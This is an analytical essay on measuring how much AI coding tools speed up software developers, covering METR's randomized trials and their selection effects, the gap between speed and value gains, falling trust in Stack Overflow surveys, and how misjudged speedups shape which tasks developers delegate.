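The evidence for a change since early 2025 is stronger than the evidence for a time saving. The returning developers' interval implies a standard error of about 0.14 on the logarithmic scale, so their saving is 1.4 standard errors from zero, while the fall in the time ratio from 1.19 to 0.82 is about 2.3 standard errors. This rough calculation treats the two estimates as independent and assumes that the ten who returned had started with the same slowdown as all sixteen. If AI had slowed the returning developers less than the others, the tools improved less than the comparison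 suggests.

Returning developers seem to have gained more than new ones, but the two estimates are only about one standard error apart, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its direction is surprising, since AI ought to help more on small, new projects.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much the effect has changed, mainly because of who and what the trial left out. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people who expected most from AI. One of the original developers, invited to return, felt torn between helping the research and using AI.

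In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be too painful.

These are selection effects, distortions that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by half on the other four. With AI, all ten take 7.7 hours instead of ten, a saving of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

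An accurate developer could therefore look overconfident. If the developer in this example correctly said that AI cuts the time needed by 23%, the trial would appear to show an error of 18 percentage points. So it would be a mistake to call the difference between what developers believed in late 2025 and the trial's 4% a perception gap.

It's hard to say how large the bias was in practice. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. If *h* is the share of work held back, measured by how long it would take by hand, the true time ratio is

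r = (1 − h)·r₁ + h·r₂

where *r*₁ is the ratio on submitted tasks and *r*₂ the ratio on the rest. Taking the new recruits' 0.96 as *r*₁, the true saving would be:

| Share of work held back | If AI halves the time for it | If AI cuts the time to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 40% | 22% | 38% |

The right-hand column matches the developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks, if that estimate was right. Developers in the first trial could tell fairly well where AI would help more, so it is reasonable for METR to think its estimates are probably lower bounds. But developers' own estimates for the missing tasks are a poor guide to how much higher the true saving is.

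The refusals are weaker evidence that AI saves time than they seem. The lower pay probably put some people off, as METR acknowledges. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, but that comparison may be as much about effort as time. In the first trial, developers kept choosing to use AI even though it slowed them down.

### Unfinished work and parallel agents

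METR noticed other problems it judged less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up mainly on the hardest ones, AI would look less helpful than it is. Some also said AI changed the quality of their work, or how much documentation and testing they added.

Coding agents also make it harder to say how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, works on an unrelated bug for 30 minutes while it runs, and then spends 5 minutes checking the result. The task took 10 minutes of the developer's attention but 40 minutes from start to finish. Recording 40 minutes for the task and another 30 for the bug counts the half-hour twice and makes AI look slow, while recording only 10 for the task may leave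 out time lost to switching back and forth.

In the first trial, the time records were the reliable part of what developers reported. When developers run several agents at once, they have to judge even how much time they spent. A new study of the perception gap would need a reliable way to measure that time before it could show that developers misjudged their speedup.

### Did some tasks and developers gain more?

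An outside reanalysis of METR's public data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. A separate model, which allowed the effect to differ between developers, estimated an average saving of 7%, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

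The difference between tasks would fit the earlier finding that developers can tell where AI helps more. But the reanalysis gives no confidence intervals, and its author chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. The threshold also favours long tasks, because it includes a ten-hour job that a developer expects to finish in nine hours with AI but excludes a one-hour job expected to take ten minutes.

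In the reanalysis, the author then tries to allow for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing half resembles the most favourable results in the data. This raises the estimated saving to 20%. The author chose these assumptions to favour a large saving and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

The calculation doesn't give an upper limit either. It probably assumes too many missing tasks at half, since METR thinks selection affected a minority. But it bases the missing savings on work that developers were willing to submit, and a job that shrinks from 20 hours to 2 is far outside that range. The data don't show how AI performed on tasks that never entered the trial.

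### What technical workers believed in 2026

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. Developers in METR's first trial believed they worked only 1.25x as fast with AI, but they were different people using older tools.

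Respondents reported smaller gains from AI when METR asked about the *value* of their work. METR worded this question in three ways, one of which asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the three versions.

METR also asked respondents to estimate the value gain at different dates. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, which was still a year away. The March 2025 figure, which respondents gave from memory, covers the period of the first trial, when AI was slowing METR's developers down. METR considers it consistent with a perceived uplift of about 32% in that trial, but 32% seems to be the developers' forecast (1.32x) rather than their later estimate (1.25x). The survey's respondents may still have remembered correctly, since they did other kinds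 of work and were asked about value rather than speed.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier misjudgment and corrected for it. They may instead have corrected too much, or their work may have given them less opportunity to benefit. If knowing about the first trial lowered their answers, that would support the idea that people report what they expect, but METR's staff also differ from other respondents in many other ways.

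METR examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more, and it doubted most of their value claims. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the other two. Seven people chosen for their extreme answers can't show how accurate the median is, but METR also thought that respondents in general might have given lower answers if they had thought about the questions longer.

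The sample also makes the medians hard to generalise. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey. About 70% of participants were paid, with payments averaging $200.

As a check on the answers, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the salaries were a language model's guesses and employers capture most of the value of their employees' work. The question was also hypothetical, so METR suggests actually taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month.

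### Speed gain and value gain

A speed gain is how much faster someone does a given set of tasks, and a value gain is how much more valuable their total output becomes. A person can be 3x as fast without producing 3x as much value, because people change what they do once some tasks take less time.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour without AI, so the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests.

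How much faster is the engineer? The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, which is 1.33x as fast. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, which is 1.5x. The value gain is somewhere in between and depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. For illustration, METR assumes

value = √(documents × pull requests)

so that producing more of only one has diminishing returns. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 1.41x.

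The measures differ more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI:

| Measure | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on the old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Value gain | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Speed gain on the new tasks | 1.5x | 3x |

The engineer in the right-hand column could truthfully report being 3x as fast while producing 2.24x the value. These numbers are only coincidentally close to the survey's medians of 3x for speed and up to 2x for value, but the example shows that respondents could give such different answers without misjudging speed or value.

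Low-value extra work can widen the gap between speed gain and value gain much further. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed gain is 3.9x. But if the website is worth no more than an hour of the person's usual work, the week produced at most 37 hours' worth of value, at least 7.5% less than a normal week without AI.

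METR calls a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". If people always chose the most valuable work and knew how much AI would help with each task, they wouldn't build the website instead of something better, and the value gain couldn't fall below the speed gain on the old tasks. But people choose tasks by the uplift they perceive, so someone who overrates the website can lose value even with a tool that really is thirty times as fast.

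One METR employee reviewed eight AI-assisted pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand. This is one person's work, but it shows that a large part of an apparent time saving can come from tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

The first trial avoided most of this problem, because developers seem to have chosen much the same work as usual. In the second trial, some developers said they took on different tasks with agents. Because the trial might forbid AI, the tasks they listed were probably a compromise between what they would do with it and what they would do without it. The trial's figure therefore doesn't exactly measure the speed gain on either their old work or their new work.

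### Faster coding without much more software

Even when AI tools produce useful code, companies may not finish software much sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes, issues and calendar entries, from 718 companies. They compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times, which helps to separate the tools' effect from general trends. Both assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output.

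According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but had no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and accept a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5. Chen and Stratton identify review as the bottleneck with agents, since a larger share of changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

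The lack of a significant increase doesn't mean that AI had no effect on finished software. But a developer at one of these companies could be right that they were coding much faster, even if the company released little more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study with a similar result, in which developers using AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software.

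This problem differs from the misjudgment in the 2025 trial. A developer who judges their own speedup correctly can still be wrong about what the saved time is worth, because some of the burden falls on colleagues.

### Has anyone remeasured the misjudgment?

AI tools probably do save many developers time now. The second trial's estimates shifted toward a speedup, and the tasks missing from it are probably ones where AI helps more. The models have also kept improving. METR says agents can now complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, though its evidence comes from rebuilding existing programs, which isn't typical of software work.

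A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two generations of models. Participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model further training) run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't measure how much faster either is than working by hand. It also covers only one task, where success is easy to measure and an agent can try many things.

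There is still no good test of whether people judge today's savings correctly. In its May survey report, METR wrote that it knew of only one study that had both survey answers and a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, its own trial from early 2025. The published results of the second trial include no average retrospective estimate. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no newer trial comparing work with and without AI.

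Other recent research tends to avoid developers' opinions rather than test their accuracy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses records from the tools to establish when and how heavily each developer used AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of their use at Microsoft, likewise distinguishes what developers report from what they ship. This is a sensible way to study output, but it can't show whether developers have become better at judging their own speedups.

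The closest thing to a new comparison is METR's (2026) analysis of 5,305 records of seven employees' Claude Code sessions, collected in January. A language model estimated how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the employees had spent with the tool and got speedups of about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest speedup averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others usually had little more than one.

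Several of these employees also estimated their own speedups at the end of the day or the next morning, and all their estimates were below the calculated ones. The calculation probably exaggerated AI's benefit, so this gap doesn't show that they underrated it. In most of the 34 cases that METR used as a check, the language model's estimates of how long the work would take by hand were higher than people's. They were typically within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 1x speedup from a 10x one but not to detect an error as large as the one in 2025.

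METR may also have underestimated the time spent with AI, because it counted only ten-minute windows in which the employee typed at least one message. If someone spent half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, METR might have left out much of that time. METR considers the resulting speedups a soft upper bound, so an accurate self-estimate should fall below them.

The survey's 3x can't settle the question either, because nobody has measured how fast the respondents actually were. If they misjudged AI by the same proportion as the developers in the first trial, with a belief factor of 0.67, their true time ratio would be 0.33 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.5. They would be twice as fast with AI, but their work would take 50% longer than they believed. If their true ratio were 0.96, as for the new developers in the second trial, their belief factor would be about 0.35 and their judgment would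 be far worse than in 2025. If they really were 3x as fast, they would have judged their speedup correctly.

The second trial's data could partly answer this question, because developers again forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Researchers could compare the average forecast saving with the measured saving on the same tasks. Tasks that developers withheld wouldn't distort the comparison, because they would be missing from both averages, but unfinished tasks and unreliable time records could. The result would apply only to work that developers were willing to risk doing without AI, and it would test what they expected rather than what they believed afterwards.

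## Why did use of AI tools rise while trust in them fell?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year and has asked about AI tools since 2023. The share who use the tools has grown quickly, while the share who trust the tools' output dropped sharply in 2025. Developers can distrust a tool's output and still use it because they think it saves time. A change in who answered the trust question probably also explains part of the drop.

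The figures for 2025 come from the results of Stack Overflow (2025), and those for the earlier years from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Use them or plan to soon | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| View them favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | Similar to 2024 | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | Similar to 2024 | 30% | 46% |

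Trust barely changed between 2023 and 2024, so the whole drop happened in the following year. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) says the 2025 survey ran from May 29 to June 23, before METR published its trial, so news of the slowdown can't have caused the drop.

### 33% or 29%?

Reports give the 2025 trust figure as both 33% and 29%. In the survey's tables, 3.1% of respondents "highly trust" the accuracy of AI output and 29.6% "somewhat trust" it, for a total of about 33%. Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives the lower figure, reporting that trust fell from 40% to 29%. Those numbers match the "somewhat trust" answers alone, which fell from 40.3% to 29.6%, with the decimals dropped.

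Trust fell by 10 or 11 points, depending on whether the count includes the few people who highly trust AI. Comparing 43% with 29% exaggerates the fall because only the 43% includes them.

The same post contains a mistake that matters more for judging speed. In the tables, 66% is the share of developers who had encountered AI solutions that were almost right, but the post gives it as the share who spend more time fixing such code. The question didn't cover how long fixes took. In the tables, 45% found debugging AI-generated code more time-consuming.

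### Who answered the trust question?

Stack Overflow seems to have asked only current users of AI tools about trust in 2024, but everyone in 2025. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about use. About 37,600 of them used the tools, and almost the same number, 37,302, answered the question about trust. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, although only about 26,400 used the tools.

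People who avoid AI tools presumably trust them less, so adding them would lower average trust even if no user had changed their mind. To see how much this could matter, suppose that non-users made up 21.5% of those who answered the trust question, as they did for the question about use. If a share *n* of the non-users trust AI, then the share of users who trust it is

(32.7% − 21.5% × n) ÷ 78.5%

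The same calculation works for distrust. The results depend heavily on what one assumes about non-users:

| | Trust | Neither | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in 2024 | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| All respondents in 2025 | 33% | 22% | 46% |
| Users in 2025, if 10% of non-users trust AI and 70% distrust it | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Users in 2025, if all non-users distrust AI | 42% | 28% | 31% |

In the last row, users' opinions are almost the same as in 2024. That row's assumption about non-users is too extreme, since a quarter of them planned to start using AI soon and some must have thought well of it. The row above seems more realistic, though its numbers are still guesses. With those numbers, trust among users fell by 4 points instead of 10, and distrust rose by 9 instead of 15.

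The drop in favourable views has the same problem. The number of answers in 2024 matches the number of people who used AI tools or planned to, while in 2025 nearly everyone answered. The share with a "very unfavourable" view rose from 1.2% to 9.6%, which would be a large change of opinion in one year but is easy to explain if Stack Overflow had started asking the 16% of the sample who neither used AI tools nor wanted to.

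Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so anyone could remove the non-users from the 2025 data and check whether trust fell among users. Until someone does, the rise in use is much better established than any such fall.

Even the right comparison would leave some doubt, because the surveys don't follow the same people. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that its frequent visitors are more likely to see the survey. The number of respondents fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. If developers who are happy with AI answers have stopped visiting the site, the remaining respondents may be more sceptical than developers in general. I don't know of any evidence that tests this.

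Average trust could also depend on which countries the respondents come from. Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, trust ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, according to Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

### Did trust keep falling in 2026?

Stack Overflow published its next annual survey on October 6, 2026, with 30,903 responses. Nearly half of respondents said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026).

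Neither figure continues the earlier series. The old question asked how much developers trusted the accuracy of AI output in general, without saying whether they could check it or how much depended on it. Somebody who "somewhat trusted" AI in 2025 could still refuse to trust it with an important decision, so the difference between 33% and 6.6% doesn't show that trust fell. The published accounts of the 2026 results contain no figure for the old question, so there is no basis for claiming that trust fell again. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* describes "growing distrust" but compares none of its trust figures with an earlier year.

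Stack Overflow changed its question about use as well. Until 2025 it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in their "role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used. According to TechRadar, 17.2% used none, so about 83% used some. This is 4 points more than in 2025, but the new wording alone might account for the increase, because a list can remind people of tools they would otherwise forget to count.

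There is better evidence that people use the tools more intensively. In 2025, 14% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI agents at work every day. By April 2026 the share was 37%, in a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026 and found that 68% used coding agents daily and 90% at least weekly, as @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026) reports. The two companies reach different people and may define agents differently, so comparing 37% with 68% doesn't show how fast use grew.

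Developers also switch tools quickly. In JetBrains' surveys, the share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% by the middle of the year, while the share using Cursor, the main tool in METR's first trial, fell from 18% to 12% (JetBrains, 2026). So when people say how much they trust "AI tools", they are talking about different products from one year to the next.

### Doubting the code and still saving time

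Whether AI output is accurate and whether AI saves time are separate questions. A developer may expect half of an agent's changes to contain mistakes and still think fixing them takes less time than writing everything by hand. Another may find every suggestion correct but get no benefit, because each is a line they were about to type anyway.

Developers' answers reflect this difference. Among the agent users in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only about 37% agreed that agents had improved their code quality. So at least three in ten said they were more productive but did not say their code was better. In a separate question, which many non-users also answered, 87% were concerned about agents' accuracy.

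JetBrains' *State of the Developer Ecosystem* report, based on 28,945 developers, has similar results. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), regular AI users gave these answers:

| What regular users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Faster coding | 76% |
| Faster repetitive work | 74% |
| Higher overall productivity | 73% |
| More time reviewing AI output | 58% |
| More time correcting or rewriting it | 42% |
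| Difficulty getting the expected result | 38% |

If both percentages refer to the same people, at least 31% of them reported both higher productivity and more time spent reviewing, since 73% and 58% add up to 131%. These developers noticed the extra reviewing time and still thought AI made them more productive overall. They may have been right, but JetBrains didn't measure how long anything took.

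Developers can reasonably use a tool they don't trust if each attempt takes little time. Suppose a piece of code would take 30 minutes to write by hand, but only 10 minutes to clean up if the AI's version is usable. If prompting and checking take 2 minutes, the tool is worth trying even if it succeeds only 15% of the time, though few people would say they trust the accuracy of a tool with that success rate.

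Use could also rise while trust falls if developers give AI larger jobs. Suppose a developer starts giving an agent work that would take four hours by hand. Each attempt takes 30 minutes of prompting and checking, and a usable result needs another 40 minutes of cleanup. A usable result spares the developer 200 minutes, so an attempt saves time on average if it succeeds more than 15% of the time (30 ÷ 200). If the agent succeeds on 40% of these jobs, while an older tool succeeded on 80% of smaller ones, the developer can reasonably trust each result less and use AI more. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2025, when most developers didn't yet use agents.

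Some evidence suggests that developers' trust in AI depends on whether they can check its output. The strongest comes from Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. In 2025, developers were also most reluctant to use AI for deployment and monitoring (putting software into service and watching for failures), where mistakes can be expensive before anyone finds them. Of those who named tasks they didn't plan to use AI for, 76% included deployment and monitoring, while 29% included writing code.

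Checking AI-generated code can take a lot of effort, though. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company Sonar of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year, in which 38% said that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code written by people. Sonar (2026) describes its results as evidence of a "verification bottleneck", but it sells tools that check code automatically, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers distrust AI code and struggle to review it.

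The company's best-known figure, that 96% of developers don't *fully* trust AI-generated code to work correctly, also sounds worse than it is, because plenty of developers wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code either. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 3% of respondents highly trusted AI output, but only 46% said they distrusted it. Most of the difference between 96% and 46% may come from how the questions were worded.

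### Do people lose trust by using AI more?

People who use AI tools more will see more of the tools' mistakes. If a tool gets one answer in ten wrong, someone who asks it five questions a week has a 59% chance of seeing no mistakes that week. For someone who asks 50, the chance is about 0.5%. If that person had assumed the tool was nearly always right, they would soon learn otherwise. But someone who judges accuracy by the proportion of wrong answers has no reason to trust the tool less just because they see more answers.

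The little evidence available suggests that daily users trust AI more than occasional users do, the opposite of what one might expect if heavy use destroyed trust. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in an early 2026 survey about learning, 38% of daily AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier, compared with 47% of weekly users.

This doesn't rule out the explanation, because people who trust AI more are also likely to choose to use it more. *Trust in AI*, from Google's software development research programme DORA, takes this view. It draws on several studies at Google and advises organisations to build developers' trust so that they use AI more. Google sells AI coding tools, so it would benefit if organisations followed the advice. But the idea is plausible, and it can hold even if average trust falls as use grows. The most trusting developers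 may be the heaviest users at any given time, while everybody becomes a little less trusting each year. Researchers would have to survey the same developers several times to tell whether using AI had changed their trust.

New users may have lowered average trust even if existing users trusted AI as much as before. The share of developers who use AI tools rose from 62% to 79% between 2024 and 2025, so if nobody stopped, about a fifth of users in 2025 were new. Suppose 43% of existing users still trusted AI but only 20% of new ones did, perhaps because doubts had kept them from starting earlier. Trust among all users would then be 38%, close to the 2025 estimate adjusted for the change in who answered. The 20% is a guess, and new users may instead have been young developers, who were slightly more trusting than experienced ones in 2025 (34% of those with up to five years' work experience trusted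 AI, compared with 31% of those with more than ten).

### Do employers make people use it?

Employers can increase the use of a tool without increasing trust in it. Stack Overflow says in *Agents on a leash* that executives' support is shaping which tools companies adopt. In its April survey, 52% of software architects, 50% of senior executives and 40% of developers used agents daily, compared with 28% of academic researchers. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers and students use agents less partly because they lack the productivity goals of a typical workplace.

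But 38% of the students used agents daily, almost the same share as the developers, and students don't have an employer telling them to. Executives who use agents themselves don't necessarily require their staff to, and some employers have restricted agent use. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company had strict rules against using agents.

Developers can also feel pressure from the industry to use AI. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), Marc Backes, a senior software engineer, says his manager isn't pushing him to use AI, but he would be left behind if he didn't keep up with the industry. He finds the work less fulfilling. He might well use AI every day without trusting it or thinking it makes him faster.

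The most useful evidence would come from asking developers whether they had a choice about using AI. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) includes a question about whether using AI at work feels mandatory, but the question alone doesn't show how many people said yes. Employers' requirements probably explain some of the rise in use, but they can't explain all of it, because the developers in METR's first trial were free to work without AI and mostly chose to use it.

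### Does distrust protect against misjudging speed?

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard" as agents become more autonomous. Scepticism may well protect developers from bad code if it makes them look for mistakes, but it's much less clear that it helps them judge how long the work takes.

A developer who doubts every output will check every output, and checking takes time. If the developer then overlooks part of that time, more checking means a larger error. Suppose that a task would take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, prompting, waiting and the developer's own coding take 35 minutes. One developer then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the output, and a more distrustful one spends 45. Both overlook half of the checking when they think back on the task:

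| | Some checking | More checking |
|---|---|---|
| True time with AI | 65 min | 80 min |
| Time the developer counts | 50 min | 57.5 min |
| True change in task time | 8% more | 33% more |
| Believed change | 17% less | 4% less |
| Perception gap | 25 points | 37.5 points |

The distrustful developer believes the tool saves less time, but their estimate is less accurate. Distrust would improve the estimate only if it also led them to count more of the time they spend checking.

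Developers might overlook some of the time they spend checking AI output because checking resembles the rest of their work. JetBrains (2026), introducing its study of editor logs, cites research in which developers spent 70% of their time understanding code by reading, navigating and reviewing it. Someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's changes may remember it as ordinary work instead of time added by using AI.

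In METR's first trial, three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code they used, and all of them said they had to modify it. They still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. This is the best evidence that careful checking doesn't prevent the misjudgment, although people can read code carefully without distrusting it. The recordings show that developers spent too little time reviewing code for overlooked checking to account for the misjudgment.

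Many developers do seem to notice the extra reviewing, since 58% reported it in the JetBrains survey. But it is easier to notice that reviewing takes longer than to know how much longer. A developer who remembers an extra ten minutes, when it was really thirty, would give JetBrains the same answer as one who remembers correctly.

Distrust might instead help by discouraging developers from trying AI on tasks where it is likely to fail. They would waste fewer hours, so their belief that AI saves time would be closer to the truth even if they were no better at estimating. But if distrust worked mainly this way, distrustful developers would probably use AI less, and many use it every day.

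Distrust does not always lead to checking, either. In Sonar's survey, only 48% of developers said they always check AI-generated code before committing it. At least 48% must therefore both lack full trust in AI code and sometimes commit it without checking, so they probably rely on AI more than they would say they trust it. Skipping the check can be sensible for a throwaway prototype, but in other cases developers lose time later. A developer who skips a ten-minute check and spends two hours on the resulting bug next month may never connect the bug with AI, and will remember the original task as quick.

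These surveys can't show whether developers who distrust AI judge their speed better, because none of them measured how well developers judge their speed. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a trust question to a randomized trial like METR's, though the trial would have to be much larger than METR's first one. If distrust helps, the developers who trust AI least should misjudge their speed the least.

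## How does a misjudged speedup change what developers delegate?

Developers in METR's first trial took longer with AI, although they could have stopped using it whenever they noticed it slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers overused AI because they overestimated how much it helped them.

This explanation assumes that developers chose between using AI and working by hand based mainly on speed. If they did, the size of their misjudgment determines which tasks they would wrongly give to AI.

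### A rule for delegating

Delegation means giving a task, or part of it, to an AI tool instead of doing it oneself. A developer who cares only about time should delegate a task if its time ratio is below 1. But developers can only go by the ratio they believe in, which is the true ratio multiplied by their belief factor. They will therefore delegate whenever

belief factor × true time ratio < 1

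The trial's averages give a belief factor of about 0.67. A developer with that bias would delegate any task whose true ratio of AI time to manual time is below 1 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.49. For example, a task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 85 with AI would seem to take only 57 with AI, so the developer would delegate it.

Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take an hour by hand:

| True time ratio | Time with AI | Believed time with AI | Faster choice | Developer's choice |
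|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42 min | 28 min | AI | AI |
| 0.9 | 54 min | 36 min | AI | AI |
| 1.1 | 66 min | 44 min | By hand | AI |
| 1.3 | 78 min | 52 min | By hand | AI |
| 1.6 | 96 min | 64 min | By hand | By hand |

Someone who judged every task correctly would delegate the first two and finish all five in 4.6 hours. The biased developer delegates four and takes 5.0 hours, as long as without AI, but believes the work took about 3.7 hours. AI saves 24 minutes on the first two tasks, but wrongly delegating the other two adds 24 minutes.

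Overuse of this kind could have caused the trial's whole slowdown. Suppose developers left AI unused on one in six of the tasks that allowed it, as in the labelled recordings, and those tasks took their normal time. The other tasks must then have had an average ratio of about 1.23 to bring the overall ratio to 1.19. This is below the limit of 1.49, so the misjudgment was large enough. But the check is weak, because the belief factor is itself calculated from the 19% slowdown. The explanation also requires that AI slowed developers down on at least about half of the tasks they used it for.

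Developers say they decide what to delegate partly by judging whether an agent would save them time or effort. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. But 51% also said they work without one to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

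The rule overpredicts AI use in an experiment that measured beliefs, times and choices on the same tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave Americans simple jobs such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. One group predicted that the tasks would take an average of 99 seconds without help and 43 with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned another group to work with or without the chatbot, and the actual averages were 94 seconds without it and 86 with it. That gives a belief factor of about 0.48, so people who followed the rule would use AI on any task where it took less than about 2.1 times as long as working without it.

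The easier versions of the tasks took 17% longer with AI (70 seconds instead of 60), well within that limit. But when Yu and colleagues let a third sample choose, people used AI on only 38% of the easier tasks. Many people evidently have other reasons to do a small job themselves, or don't share the average belief. That was still nearly twice the share of easy tasks on which people had said they would prefer to use AI, and using it on those tasks saved no time on average.

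### Which errors cost time?

A single belief factor for every task is too simple because it implies that developers rank tasks perfectly by how much AI helps, which METR's first trial doesn't show. It also hides which tasks they misjudge. Suppose the developer in the example had a belief factor of 0.5 for the first two tasks and 0.95 for the other three. They would think the work had taken 3.8 hours, almost the same as before, but they would correctly delegate only the first two tasks and finish in 4.6 hours.

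Developers who overrate AI lose time when they use it on tasks where it makes the work somewhat slower, but not on tasks where it helps anyway. An average perception gap doesn't measure this loss, so two developers with the same gap could lose very different amounts of time.

Limited evidence suggests that developers don't much adjust how independently they let agents work to the kind of work involved. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. However, the remaining 70% may partly reflect developers adjusting to the activity in different ways. The ratings also describe how closely developers supervise an agent, not whether they use one.

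### When the tools get better

If a much better tool halved every ratio in the five-task example, the ratios would be 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.8, and AI would save time on every task. The biased developer and one with perfect judgment would both delegate all five tasks and finish in 2.8 hours. The biased developer would think the work took 1.9 hours and might promise too much next time, but the bias would no longer change which tasks they delegate.

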